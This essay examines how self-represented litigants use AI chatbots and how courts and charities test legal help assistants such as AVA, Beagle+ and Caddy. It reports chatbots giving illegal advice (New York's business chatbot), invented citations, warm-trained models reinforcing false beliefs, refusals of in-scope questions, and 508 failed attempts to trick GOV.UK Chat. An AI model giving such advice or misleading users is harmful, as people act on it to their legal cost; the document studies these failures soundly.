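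In *Hancox v Kenneth Sutherland and Others*, a UK Employment Appeal Tribunal case listed under *practice and procedure* in Employment Cases Update, a claimant used ChatGPT to produce a 300-page skeleton argument, a document that is supposed to outline the points a party will make. At two minutes a page, it would take ten hours to read, and the other side would have to read it too. The case shows how easily one person can now create work for everyone else involved. The document can't have caused the claimant's loss in the employment tribunal, which had thrown out the claim before the appeal.

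It is much less clear that AI is increasing the number of employment claims. Scottish Legal News' *AI submissions blamed for 39 per cent rise in Employment Tribunal claims* links the rise to AI in its headline, but the judges' warning it reports is about the volume and complexity of submissions rather than the number of claims. EconoTimes' *Employment Judges Say AI May Complicate Claims as UK Reports Savings* (2026) reports that judges themselves call the evidence on complexity anecdotal. Whatever the cause, the tribunals have a serious backlog, with about 70,000 individual claims open at the end of June 2026.

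County court claims in England and Wales are similarly hard to interpret. They rose by 30%, from 319,242 in the last quarter of 2022 to 415,807 in the last quarter of 2025. The legal charity JUSTICE, which gives these figures in *One in six people with a legal problem turning to AI* (2026), notes that the starting point was unusually low and that the rise may reflect recovery from the pandemic. The total also includes claims by companies, so it is weak evidence about people drafting at home.

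### Cases that don't exist

Websites now track court decisions that deal with hallucinated citations. According to Mach, self-represented people submitted the invented material in the vast majority of those decisions.

The frequent appearance of self-represented people in trackers of false citations doesn't show that they are more careless than lawyers. In Canadian family courts, 65% of active cases in 2024–25 had at least one self-represented party at some point, so they would appear often in any list of errors. The trackers also include only cases where someone noticed the false citation and a judge wrote about it. Judges may be quicker to suspect a document from someone without a lawyer. A fair comparison would require checking the citations in a random sample of filings from both groups.

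Lawyers make the same mistake. Lou and Shin cite an April 2026 New York Times report that a leading American law firm admitted AI hallucinations had caused errors in a court filing. They also cite a 2024 study in which GPT-4 hallucinated in 58% of its answers about federal court cases and Llama 2 in 88%. Those rates don't apply to current models, which are far better. But as invented cases become rarer, people may check for them less.

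Anyone can easily expose an invented case by searching for it in a database. It takes much longer to discover that a real case doesn't support the point it's cited for, because somebody has to read the case and understand the law. The experiments on reliance give little reason to expect self-represented people to do that, so the judge or the other side usually has to. If the other side has no lawyer either, the judge may well have to do it alone.

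### What people ask chatbots about legal problems

Court records miss most legal uses of AI because many disputes never reach court. The best evidence on ordinary use comes from a UK survey reported in JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs*. JUSTICE and the Administrative Fairness Lab, a university research group, surveyed 3,287 people between December 2025 and January 2026. Of the 1,428 who had been in a legal dispute in the previous two years, 233 (16.3%) had used a chatbot for help with it. The share was 26% among people aged 18 to 24 and 10% among those aged 55 to 64.

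The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies. The sample matched the population in age, gender and ethnicity, but everyone in it was comfortable online, so the true share is probably lower. Use may have grown since the survey.

Hardly anyone relied on the chatbot alone.

| People with a recent legal dispute | Used a chatbot | Didn't |
|---|---|---|
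| Average number of sources of help | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| Got advice from a solicitor | 33.9% | 44.6% |

Only 6% of chatbot users, or about 14 people, had no other source. This is mildly reassuring, because users with another source might catch a wrong answer. But the other sources include friends, family and search engines, which may be no better for spotting a legal mistake. We can't tell from the survey whether the lower use of solicitors means that chatbots replace them or that people who can't afford a solicitor turn to a chatbot.

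Seventy-seven people shared their chatbot conversations. Many asked a direct question about their rights over a faulty product, a tenancy deposit or a dismissal. Others pasted in their own letter and asked for a firmer or friendlier version. One person wanted a script for a phone call with a bailiff, and another asked the chatbot to put an email from their solicitor into "normal person language". A few used it to check on their lawyers, including one whose solicitor had verified a building's height on Google Maps.

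A guided interview can't handle most of these requests. It can produce a letter but can't soften one the user has already written. The requests also differ in risk. A bad rewrite of a complaint email is easy to notice and does little harm, while a wrong answer about a deadline can lose the case. A single figure for "use of AI for legal advice" combines both kinds of request.

Some people wanted comfort as well as information, and told the chatbot that they felt frightened or powerless. JUSTICE warns that this could make the legal answers less reliable, because there is evidence that chatbots trained to be warm make more mistakes and reinforce false beliefs. The survey didn't test whether the replies were correct, and the researchers don't yet know whether people acted on them. They plan follow-up interviews. Until they know whether the answers help people, JUSTICE's suggestion that chatbots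 may widen the gap between younger, employed men and everyone else remains a guess.

### Tests that assume a lawyer is present

Chatbots now do well on legal benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions for scoring models. But Lou and Shin point out that the questions come with the facts already sorted. Benchmarks such as LegalBench and LEXam, which uses law school exams, therefore measure only legal reasoning and not the separate skill of lawyering, which includes finding the relevant facts in a confused story. Their design also rests on the unstated assumption that a lawyer will read the answer and catch mistakes.

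One participant in the UK survey described a quarrel with neighbours over parking and a boundary, then wrote "Talk to me about law". Law exams don't include questions like this. A useful reply would require working out who owns the land, what the neighbours have done and what the person wants, and then deciding whether law is the best remedy.

Lou and Shin therefore treat a benchmark score as an upper bound on what self-represented people can expect. They think the gap between benchmark scores and actual performance could widen as models improve. They cite research by Kirichenko and colleagues, which found that training models to reason better made them on average 24% worse at declining questions they couldn't answer. A model might get more exam questions right but also become more willing to answer a tenant who had left out a crucial date. This risk is plausible, but the 2025 research covered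 general questions and didn't follow the advice through to any legal result.

Their own experiment is too small to settle much. They took 100 multiple-choice questions from LEXam and made them harder to read, either by adding a typing error every two to four words or by surrounding the question with sentences about beautiful scenery. Three small OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025 generally got fewer answers right, and their ranking changed. With 100 questions, a difference of several points between models could easily be chance. Today's models are also much stronger, and few people make so many typing errors.

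More importantly, the altered questions still contained every fact needed for the answer, while self-represented people often leave some out. Researchers could adapt the mock-portal experiment by Toy-Cronin and colleagues by having lay participants describe the invented dispute to a chatbot. They could then check whether the chatbot asks for the missing facts and whether its final advice is right. The 77 conversations from the UK survey could show them how people describe real disputes.

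## Building and testing a generative legal help assistant

An organisation that runs its own assistant can test it on questions from the people it serves instead of relying on law exams. A few courts and charities have done this and published part of the results. Most of their tests are small, and they usually measure whether the answers were right, not whether anyone's case went better.

### Three assistants in use

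Alaska's courts run the Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA), a chatbot that answers questions about probate, the court process for dealing with a dead person's property. According to the Alaska Court System's *Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA)*, the chatbot draws only on the court's web pages, and each answer links to those pages so users can check it. AVA doesn't tell people what to do in their case and can't review a form they have filled in.

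Alaska's court system expected its chatbot, AVA, to take three months to build, but it took more than 15, according to NBC News' *Alaska's court system built an AI chatbot. It didn’t go smoothly* (2026). The developers had told AVA to use only approved material, yet early versions sent people who wanted legal help to the alumni network of an Alaska law school, even though the state has no law school. Stacey Marz, the court system's administrative director, had wanted AVA to do what human staff do for callers, but lowered that goal because some answers were inaccurate or incomplete.

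The team wrote 91 test questions, such as which form to use to transfer a dead relative's car. Checking the answers took so long that they cut the list to 16. *February 17th, 2026, Court Leader’s Advantage Podcast Episode* (2026), from a podcast for court managers, puts the number at 15. The court released AVA in January 2026 and still offered it on its self-help site in May. The court doesn't appear to have published AVA's score on either the full or the shortened list, though it says outside organisations may audit the answers.

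People's Law School, a non-profit in British Columbia, has published much more about its chatbot, Beagle+, which answers questions about everyday legal problems from the school's own websites. In *How to test a GenAI chatbot* (2025), the school describes how three lawyers tested seven set-ups in the autumn of 2023 by rating answers to 42 difficult questions from real people. The lawyers called an answer unsafe if it was wrong on a point that affected someone's rights or next steps. A slip such as the wrong name for an agency didn't count.

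| Set-up | Safe | Unsafe | Very unsafe | Very valuable to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, first instructions | 35 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-4, first instructions | 37 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5, second instructions | 35 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-4, second instructions | 41 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-4, second instructions, less randomness | 39 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| GPT-4, third instructions | 40 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, third instructions | 41 | 0 | 1 | 25 |

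The last set-up was no safer than the fourth but far more useful, a difference that a single accuracy score would not have shown. It gave one harmful answer in 42, which was in the worst category. The true rate of harmful answers could still be as high as about 11%, although everyday questions are probably easier than these. The team revised its instructions between rounds but reused the same questions, which tends to inflate the later scores.

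Cyberjustice Laboratory's *AI as a Gateway to Justice* gives higher figures for Beagle+, with accuracy rising from 70% to 90% and then 99%. These must come from a different count, because 41 out of 42 is 98% and the earliest set-up in the published data scored 83%. The 2023 results are also weak evidence about the current version. According to People's Law School's *Beagle+*, by mid-2026 the chatbot ran on ChatGPT-5.4, a much newer model that probably makes fewer mistakes.

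Citizens Advice, a network of charities in England and Wales, gives its assistant, Caddy, to advisers instead of the public. Stanford Law School's *How AI is Augmenting Human-Led Legal Advice at Citizens Advice* describes how an adviser types a client's question into Caddy, which searches two trusted websites and drafts an answer with links. A supervisor approves, edits or rejects the draft, and the adviser then explains the approved answer to the client.

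Supervisors approved 80% of the drafts in a pilot at six offices, and answers took four minutes instead of ten. *Caddy*, a case study on the project by the UK government and a local Citizens Advice charity, also reports a randomised trial in which advisers with access to the assistant were 1.5 times as likely to resolve the client's issue. The trial is better evidence than there is for the other two assistants because it included a comparison group. But the published summaries don't define a resolved issue, and an adviser who confidently passed on a wrong answer might have recorded the issue as resolved.

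The 20% of drafts that supervisors didn't approve often involved vague questions or topics that the two websites didn't cover well. The error rate for clients is a different figure, because it depends on how many bad drafts the supervisors miss. If 100 of 1,000 drafts contained a harmful error and supervisors caught 90, ten would reach clients. Some advisers have asked to approve low-risk answers themselves. If they approved half of all drafts, containing 50 of the errors, and caught only 60% of those, 25 harmful errors would reach clients instead of ten.

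Even people with legal training can miss invented material. Gultekin-Várkonyi describes a federal judge in New Jersey who had to withdraw an opinion in July 2025 because it contained fabricated quotations. Citizens Advice could test how well its supervisors catch errors by including a few wrong drafts in a training session. By September 2026, more than 40 local offices were using Caddy and over 70 others were waiting for it, according to the government page *Building better frontline services*.

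Advisers can notice omissions more easily in a draft based on their own conversation with a client than in an answer to a stranger's question, because they know what the conversation covered. In Money Advice Trust's *Harnessing AI to transform confirmation of advice letters*, debt advisers reviewed over 500 AI-written letters summarising advice they had given to clients. More than 45% needed no changes and another 47% needed only minor ones.

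### Two failures of testing

New York City launched a chatbot for business owners in October 2023. When reporters tried it the following year, it gave them advice that would have been illegal to follow. In two examples from Wilkins's *Fight City Hall*, the chatbot told employers they could take a share of their workers' tips and told shopkeepers they could refuse cash, which a 2020 city law forbids. The answer about tips gave relevant information but drew the wrong conclusion from it, so a link to an official page doesn't guarantee that the answer follows from the page.

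Eric Adams, then the mayor, admitted that the answers were "wrong in some areas" but kept the chatbot online, according to Associated Press' *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law* (2024). The city added disclaimers, improved some answers, and seemed to narrow the range of questions the chatbot would take. It removed the chatbot in early February 2026, under a new mayor, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to Kill the NYC AI Chatbot* (2026). Building the chatbot's foundations alone had cost nearly $600,000, according to StateScoop. A lawyer with a list of common business questions could have found both mistakes before the launch. Nobody appears to have counted how many business owners followed the advice.

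DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, alleged that the company had never tested whether its documents and advice matched a human lawyer's work and hadn't hired lawyers to check their quality. DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the allegations.

The FTC's *Decision and Order*, issued in January 2025, required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and write to people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. The company can't advertise its service as performing like a lawyer unless it has "competent and reliable evidence". The order defines this as tests or other evidence that qualified people have produced and evaluated objectively, using methods their profession accepts as reliable. DoNotPay must also keep, for five years, any test or complaint that contradicts its advertising.

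The order in the FTC's *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc* (2025) covers what the company claims about its service, not the quality of the service. One advocacy group asked the FTC to require audits before launch and throughout the service's life, but the agency refused, replying that its rule on claims was sufficient. A company under the same order could therefore release an untested assistant as long as it made no promises about how well the assistant worked. The case also doesn't show how many of DoNotPay's letters were wrong, because the complaint was that nobody had checked.

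### Where to put the law

The main design choice is where the legal content of an answer comes from.

| Design | What it gains | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| The model answers freely | It takes any question in any wording, and the operator has no legal content to maintain | Answers may rest on old law or another state's law, with no agreed source to check them against |
| The model answers from approved pages | Users can check the source, and the operator can update the law by editing a page | The pages have gaps, and the model may get the wrong passage or misread the right one |
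| The model handles the conversation, and fixed rules settle deadlines, eligibility and forms | The same facts always give the same result, and lawyers can audit the rules | Somebody must write and maintain rules for every topic, and the model may still misread the user's story |

AVA and Beagle+ both use approved pages. In the usual version of this design, called retrieval-augmented generation, software cuts the pages into passages and searches for those closest in meaning to the question. It then gives those passages to the model with an instruction to answer from them. People's Law School tried giving the model ten passages of about 200 words, five such passages, and three whole pages. Short passages may leave out an exception that appears in the next paragraph. But Lou and Shin cite research by Liu and colleagues showing that models use information less well when it is in the middle of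 a long text than when it is at the beginning or end.

Alaska's team put more work into the source material, turning court documents into vetted pairs of questions and answers. AVA can also prompt users for missing details, such as the value of the estate when someone asks whether they need to go to court. This approach takes more staff time than Beagle+, which costs less than $200 a month to run, according to the Cyberjustice Laboratory.

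The deposit dispute from the beginning shows how the third design could work. The tenant writes that she moved out on 20 May, returned the keys on the 29th, and got an annoying email on 12 June about the oven and the carpet. The model picks out the facts the rules need and lists the email as a possible statement of deductions. She confirms these facts. Fixed rules then calculate the deadline, 22 June, and check that the landlord met it, so the template produces a letter about the deductions instead of a demand for the full $1,200. The plain guided interview got this wrong because she didn't recognise the email as a list of deductions.

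But the model could also take 20 May as the day she returned the keys. The rules would correctly add 21 days and reach 10 June, and the landlord's email would look two days late. The software would have made this input error, rather than the user. Suppose the model gets each of five facts right 98% of the time, and the mistakes are independent. About 96 of every 1,000 users then have at least one wrong fact. If half of them notice the error when the software asks them to confirm the facts, the other 48 still get a result based on a wrong fact.

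The confirmation screen should therefore show each fact in a plain sentence, such as "You returned the keys on 20 May". The final deadline should come directly from the rules, in wording that a person wrote. If the model rephrases it, the operator has to test for mistakes in the date again.

Free Law Project, an American non-profit, is building a similar system for courts. *A Summer of Site Visits* (Frank, 2026) describes a portal where people can follow a fixed path with buttons or use an AI assistant that draws on the same court-provided content. The first topics are evictions in Columbus, traffic tickets in Arizona and name changes in North Dakota. In Arizona, more than ten court experts spent most of a day reviewing the decision tree. They replaced "guilty" with "responsible", the term people will hear in court there, and worked out what should happen when someone has lost the ticket.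 Corrections like these improve both the fixed path and the assistant because the two share the same content.

Frank reports no results yet and doesn't describe a check that the buttons and the assistant lead to the same answer. Testers could easily check this by taking fictional users through both routes and investigating any differences in the results.

### Why generative errors are harder to trace and correct

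Unlike an error in a rule, a generative error may affect one tenant but not her neighbour with an identical problem, because they described it differently. The wording of a question affects which passages the search finds and how the model interprets them. Most assistants also generate text partly at random, so the same question can get a different answer when asked again.

An early version of Beagle+ reinforced the false belief that "private car sales are always final". It might have given that answer to someone who asked whether a sale was final, but the right answer to someone who wrote that the brakes had failed on the way home. If a fault appears with 30% of the wordings people use, 300 of every 1,000 people who ask get the wrong answer, but a tester who tries only one wording has a 70% chance of missing the fault. Trying nine wordings chosen at random cuts that chance to 4%.

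After somebody reports the error, the operator has to find its cause. The page may be wrong, the search may have picked an irrelevant passage, or the model may have ignored the passage and repeated a common myth. Changing the general instructions to prevent the error affects every conversation, so fixing an answer about cars could make one about wills worse. In the Beagle+ tests, the number of safe answers fell from 41 to 39 after the randomness was reduced. The drop may have been chance, but it shows why even a change that looks sensible needs a full retest.

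Finding the people affected by a wrong answer is also harder, because rerunning a generative assistant on saved questions may produce different text from what users originally read. The operator needs the original conversations, and someone has to read them or check the software that does. Alaska keeps transcripts but tells users not to give their names, so it could find a wrong answer and have no way to warn the person who received it.

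### Collecting questions and scoring the answers

Testing should start with real users' questions in their own words, including the spelling mistakes and missing facts. The 42 questions from People's Law School are a good model. Eight were about risky problems that its websites explained well, and another eight had no answer there at all. Nine were on topics the sites covered but weren't answered there, and five needed up-to-date law. The other twelve came from recent chatbot conversations. Questions the approved pages don't answer are important because they test whether the assistant tells the user it has no answer or makes one up.

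The operator should set some test questions aside and use them only once, after it has finished adjusting the assistant. Otherwise the assistant may do well on the 42 questions used to adjust it but not on others.

Lawyers should then score each answer and separate harmless errors from harmful ones, which a single accuracy figure can't do. GOV.UK Chat, an assistant for British government guidance, improved from 76% to 90% accuracy, according to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). Many of the answers that assessors marked inaccurate had covered only part of the question. A missing phone number or a missing deadline would lower the accuracy figure, but only the missing deadline could lose someone their case. Lawyers should therefore mark harmful omissions as well as false statements, ideally without knowing which version of the assistant wrote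 the answer.

This scoring accounts for most of the cost. One AVA set-up cost about 11 cents for 20 questions, so 50,000 questions would cost $275. If two lawyers each spend ten minutes on each of 300 answers, they need 100 hours between them.

### How many answers are enough

Suppose the lawyers find no harmful error in 300 answers. If the true rate of harmful answers were 1%, the chance of this result would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The test therefore rules out rates above roughly 1% with 95% confidence, but the true rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, if 50,000 people each asked one question, about 500 of them would get a harmful answer.

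| Answers tested, with no harmful error | Highest true rate still plausible | People affected among 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 17% | 8,500 |
| 42 | 6.9% | 3,400 |
| 91 | 3.2% | 1,600 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 500 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 50 |

For large tests, dividing three by the number of answers gives nearly the same limit. A single harmful error among the 300 answers raises the limit to about 1.6%, or nearly 800 people.

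The calculation assumes that the test questions are a random sample of what users will ask. Alaska deliberately included questions that AVA had already got wrong, so a perfect score on its 16 questions would be more reassuring than the table suggests. Asking 30 questions in ten wordings each provides less evidence than asking 300 separate questions, because the answers to different wordings of one question tend to be right or wrong together.

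Most people ask more than one question. In the GOV.UK Chat app pilot, 641 people asked 2,670 questions, or about four each. If each answer independently had a 1% chance of being harmful, nearly 2,000 of 50,000 people asking four questions each would get at least one harmful answer.

An overall rate can also hide a dangerous level of error on one topic. If 30 of the 300 test questions are about deadlines and all 30 answers are right, up to about 10% of deadline answers could still be wrong. This is a strong argument for calculating deadlines with fixed rules, because a few dozen well-chosen dates can test a rule thoroughly, whereas even thousands of answers from a model would leave some doubt.

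### Planting wrong answers

The next test gives volunteers an invented problem and measures how many of them follow the errors that remain in the assistant's answers. AVA and GOV.UK Chat both rely on links to let people check an answer. GOV.UK Chat's users said they appreciated the links, but that doesn't show that they opened them.

An operator could measure over-reliance by giving 200 volunteers the deposit dispute and having the assistant state the wrong deadline, with a link to a page containing the right one. Suppose 60 open the link, 30 notice the mistake, and the other 170 follow the wrong advice. The over-reliance rate is then 85%, and at that rate 425 of the 500 people with a harmful answer would act on it. If showing the relevant sentence from the page beside the answer raised the share who noticed to 40%, 300 would act on it.

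The volunteers should also see plenty of correct answers, so that the operator can measure under-reliance. Afterwards, the operator has to tell them which advice was wrong, because some of them probably rent and might act on it.

### Launching to a few people first

Even a good test set misses things that real users do. The Government Digital Service piloted GOV.UK Chat on the web with 10,136 people and later in the app with 641, before planning to open it to all app users. In the web pilot, some people phrased questions so ambiguously that they got no answer. The team added clarifying questions, and the assistant now answers 88% of questions within its scope. During the pilots, the team also recorded 508 attempts to trick the assistant into giving inappropriate answers, all of which failed.

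User ratings from a pilot need the same caution as any others. The Government Digital Service reports that 73% of app users found the assistant useful, but that is about 33 of only 45 survey responses. People's Law School's *Beagle+ fetches access to justice* compares the 79% of users who called Beagle+ helpful in 2024 with the 77% who said the same of legal professionals in a national survey. The similarity means little because people usually take different problems to a lawyer.

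Reading the conversations is more informative. People's Law School reports in *Beagle+ is generating attention* that its lawyers had reviewed every conversation and that it was trying out AI software to help with the review. Before the software replaces any human review, lawyers should measure how many of the harmful answers they identified are also caught by the software.

Before launch, the operator should decide which kinds of error will require taking the assistant offline and who can order this. In New York, that decision fell to a mayor who had promoted the chatbot. The operator also has to repeat the tests whenever the supplier replaces the model. Lou and Shin cite research in which requests with missing information were twice as likely as complete ones to get worse results after a change of model or instructions. An upgrade may therefore give worse answers to people who leave out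 information, even if it improves the answers to complete questions.

### Following the case

Finally, the operator has to find out what happened to people who used the assistant, since a correct answer doesn't help someone who can't act on it. In Britain, the Centre for Homelessness Impact is running a randomized trial of a housing advice chatbot that assesses people's situations and drafts letters to landlords or the council. The trial will measure whether the chatbot reduces the number of people to whom councils owe a legal duty because of homelessness.

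That number could rise even if the chatbot helps people. The chatbot may reduce it by helping some tenants keep their homes, but increase it by helping others write to the council for help they would never have known to request. If 30 people in 1,000 avoid homelessness and 30 others successfully ask the council for help, the number stays the same, although 60 people have benefited. The researchers would need to follow at least a sample of individual cases to distinguish this from a chatbot that did nothing.

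Alaska could run a simpler version by showing the AVA link to a random half of visitors to its probate pages. A code on each downloaded form, identifying the visitor's group, would let the court compare how many forms each group files and how many the clerks reject, without visitors having to give the chatbot their names.

### What caution costs

All this testing takes time, and people will still have legal problems while it goes on. Some will ask a general chatbot, as about one in six people with a recent dispute had done in the UK survey, and others will get no help.

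Suppose 10,000 people a year have questions that a court's new assistant could answer, and 2% of its answers would contain a harmful error. If the court launches now, 200 people get a harmful answer. If it waits a year, 6,000 of them ask a general chatbot with a harmful error rate of 5%, so 300 get a harmful answer, and the other 4,000 ask nobody. If the chatbot's rate is also 2%, waiting leads to 120 harmful answers, and the choice depends on how much an answer would help the other 4,000.

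The court needs to know how its assistant compares with what people would use instead. It can test this cheaply by putting the same questions to a general chatbot and having the same lawyers grade both sets of answers. Existing comparisons are mixed. The Government Digital Service says GOV.UK Chat scores higher than popular chatbots on government questions. But in a test of legal research by Vals AI (2025), a general chatbot came within four points of the specialised legal products, and all of them beat the lawyers, who scored 69%. Legal research questions are much tidier than a frightened tenant's message, but the result still makes it risky to assume that an official assistant will be safer than a general chatbot.

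Refusals raise the same problem. GOV.UK Chat doesn't answer 12% of the questions within its scope. This may prevent some errors, but people who then ask a general chatbot may still get a wrong answer, and the operator won't know. A refusal protects people when it directs them to someone who can answer. The Government Digital Service hopes to eventually connect users to departmental staff, but a legal aid office that already turns away half the people who ask for help may have no staff available to take such referrals.

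Marz argued for a higher standard because a wrong answer about probate could be "incredibly damaging" to a family. People may also trust a court's chatbot more than a general one, so the same mistake could do more harm coming from the court. These risks justify keeping AVA away from questions it handles badly, but they are a weaker reason to withhold the answers it gets right. Nobody appears to have counted how many Alaskans took their probate questions to a general chatbot during the 15 months they waited for AVA.
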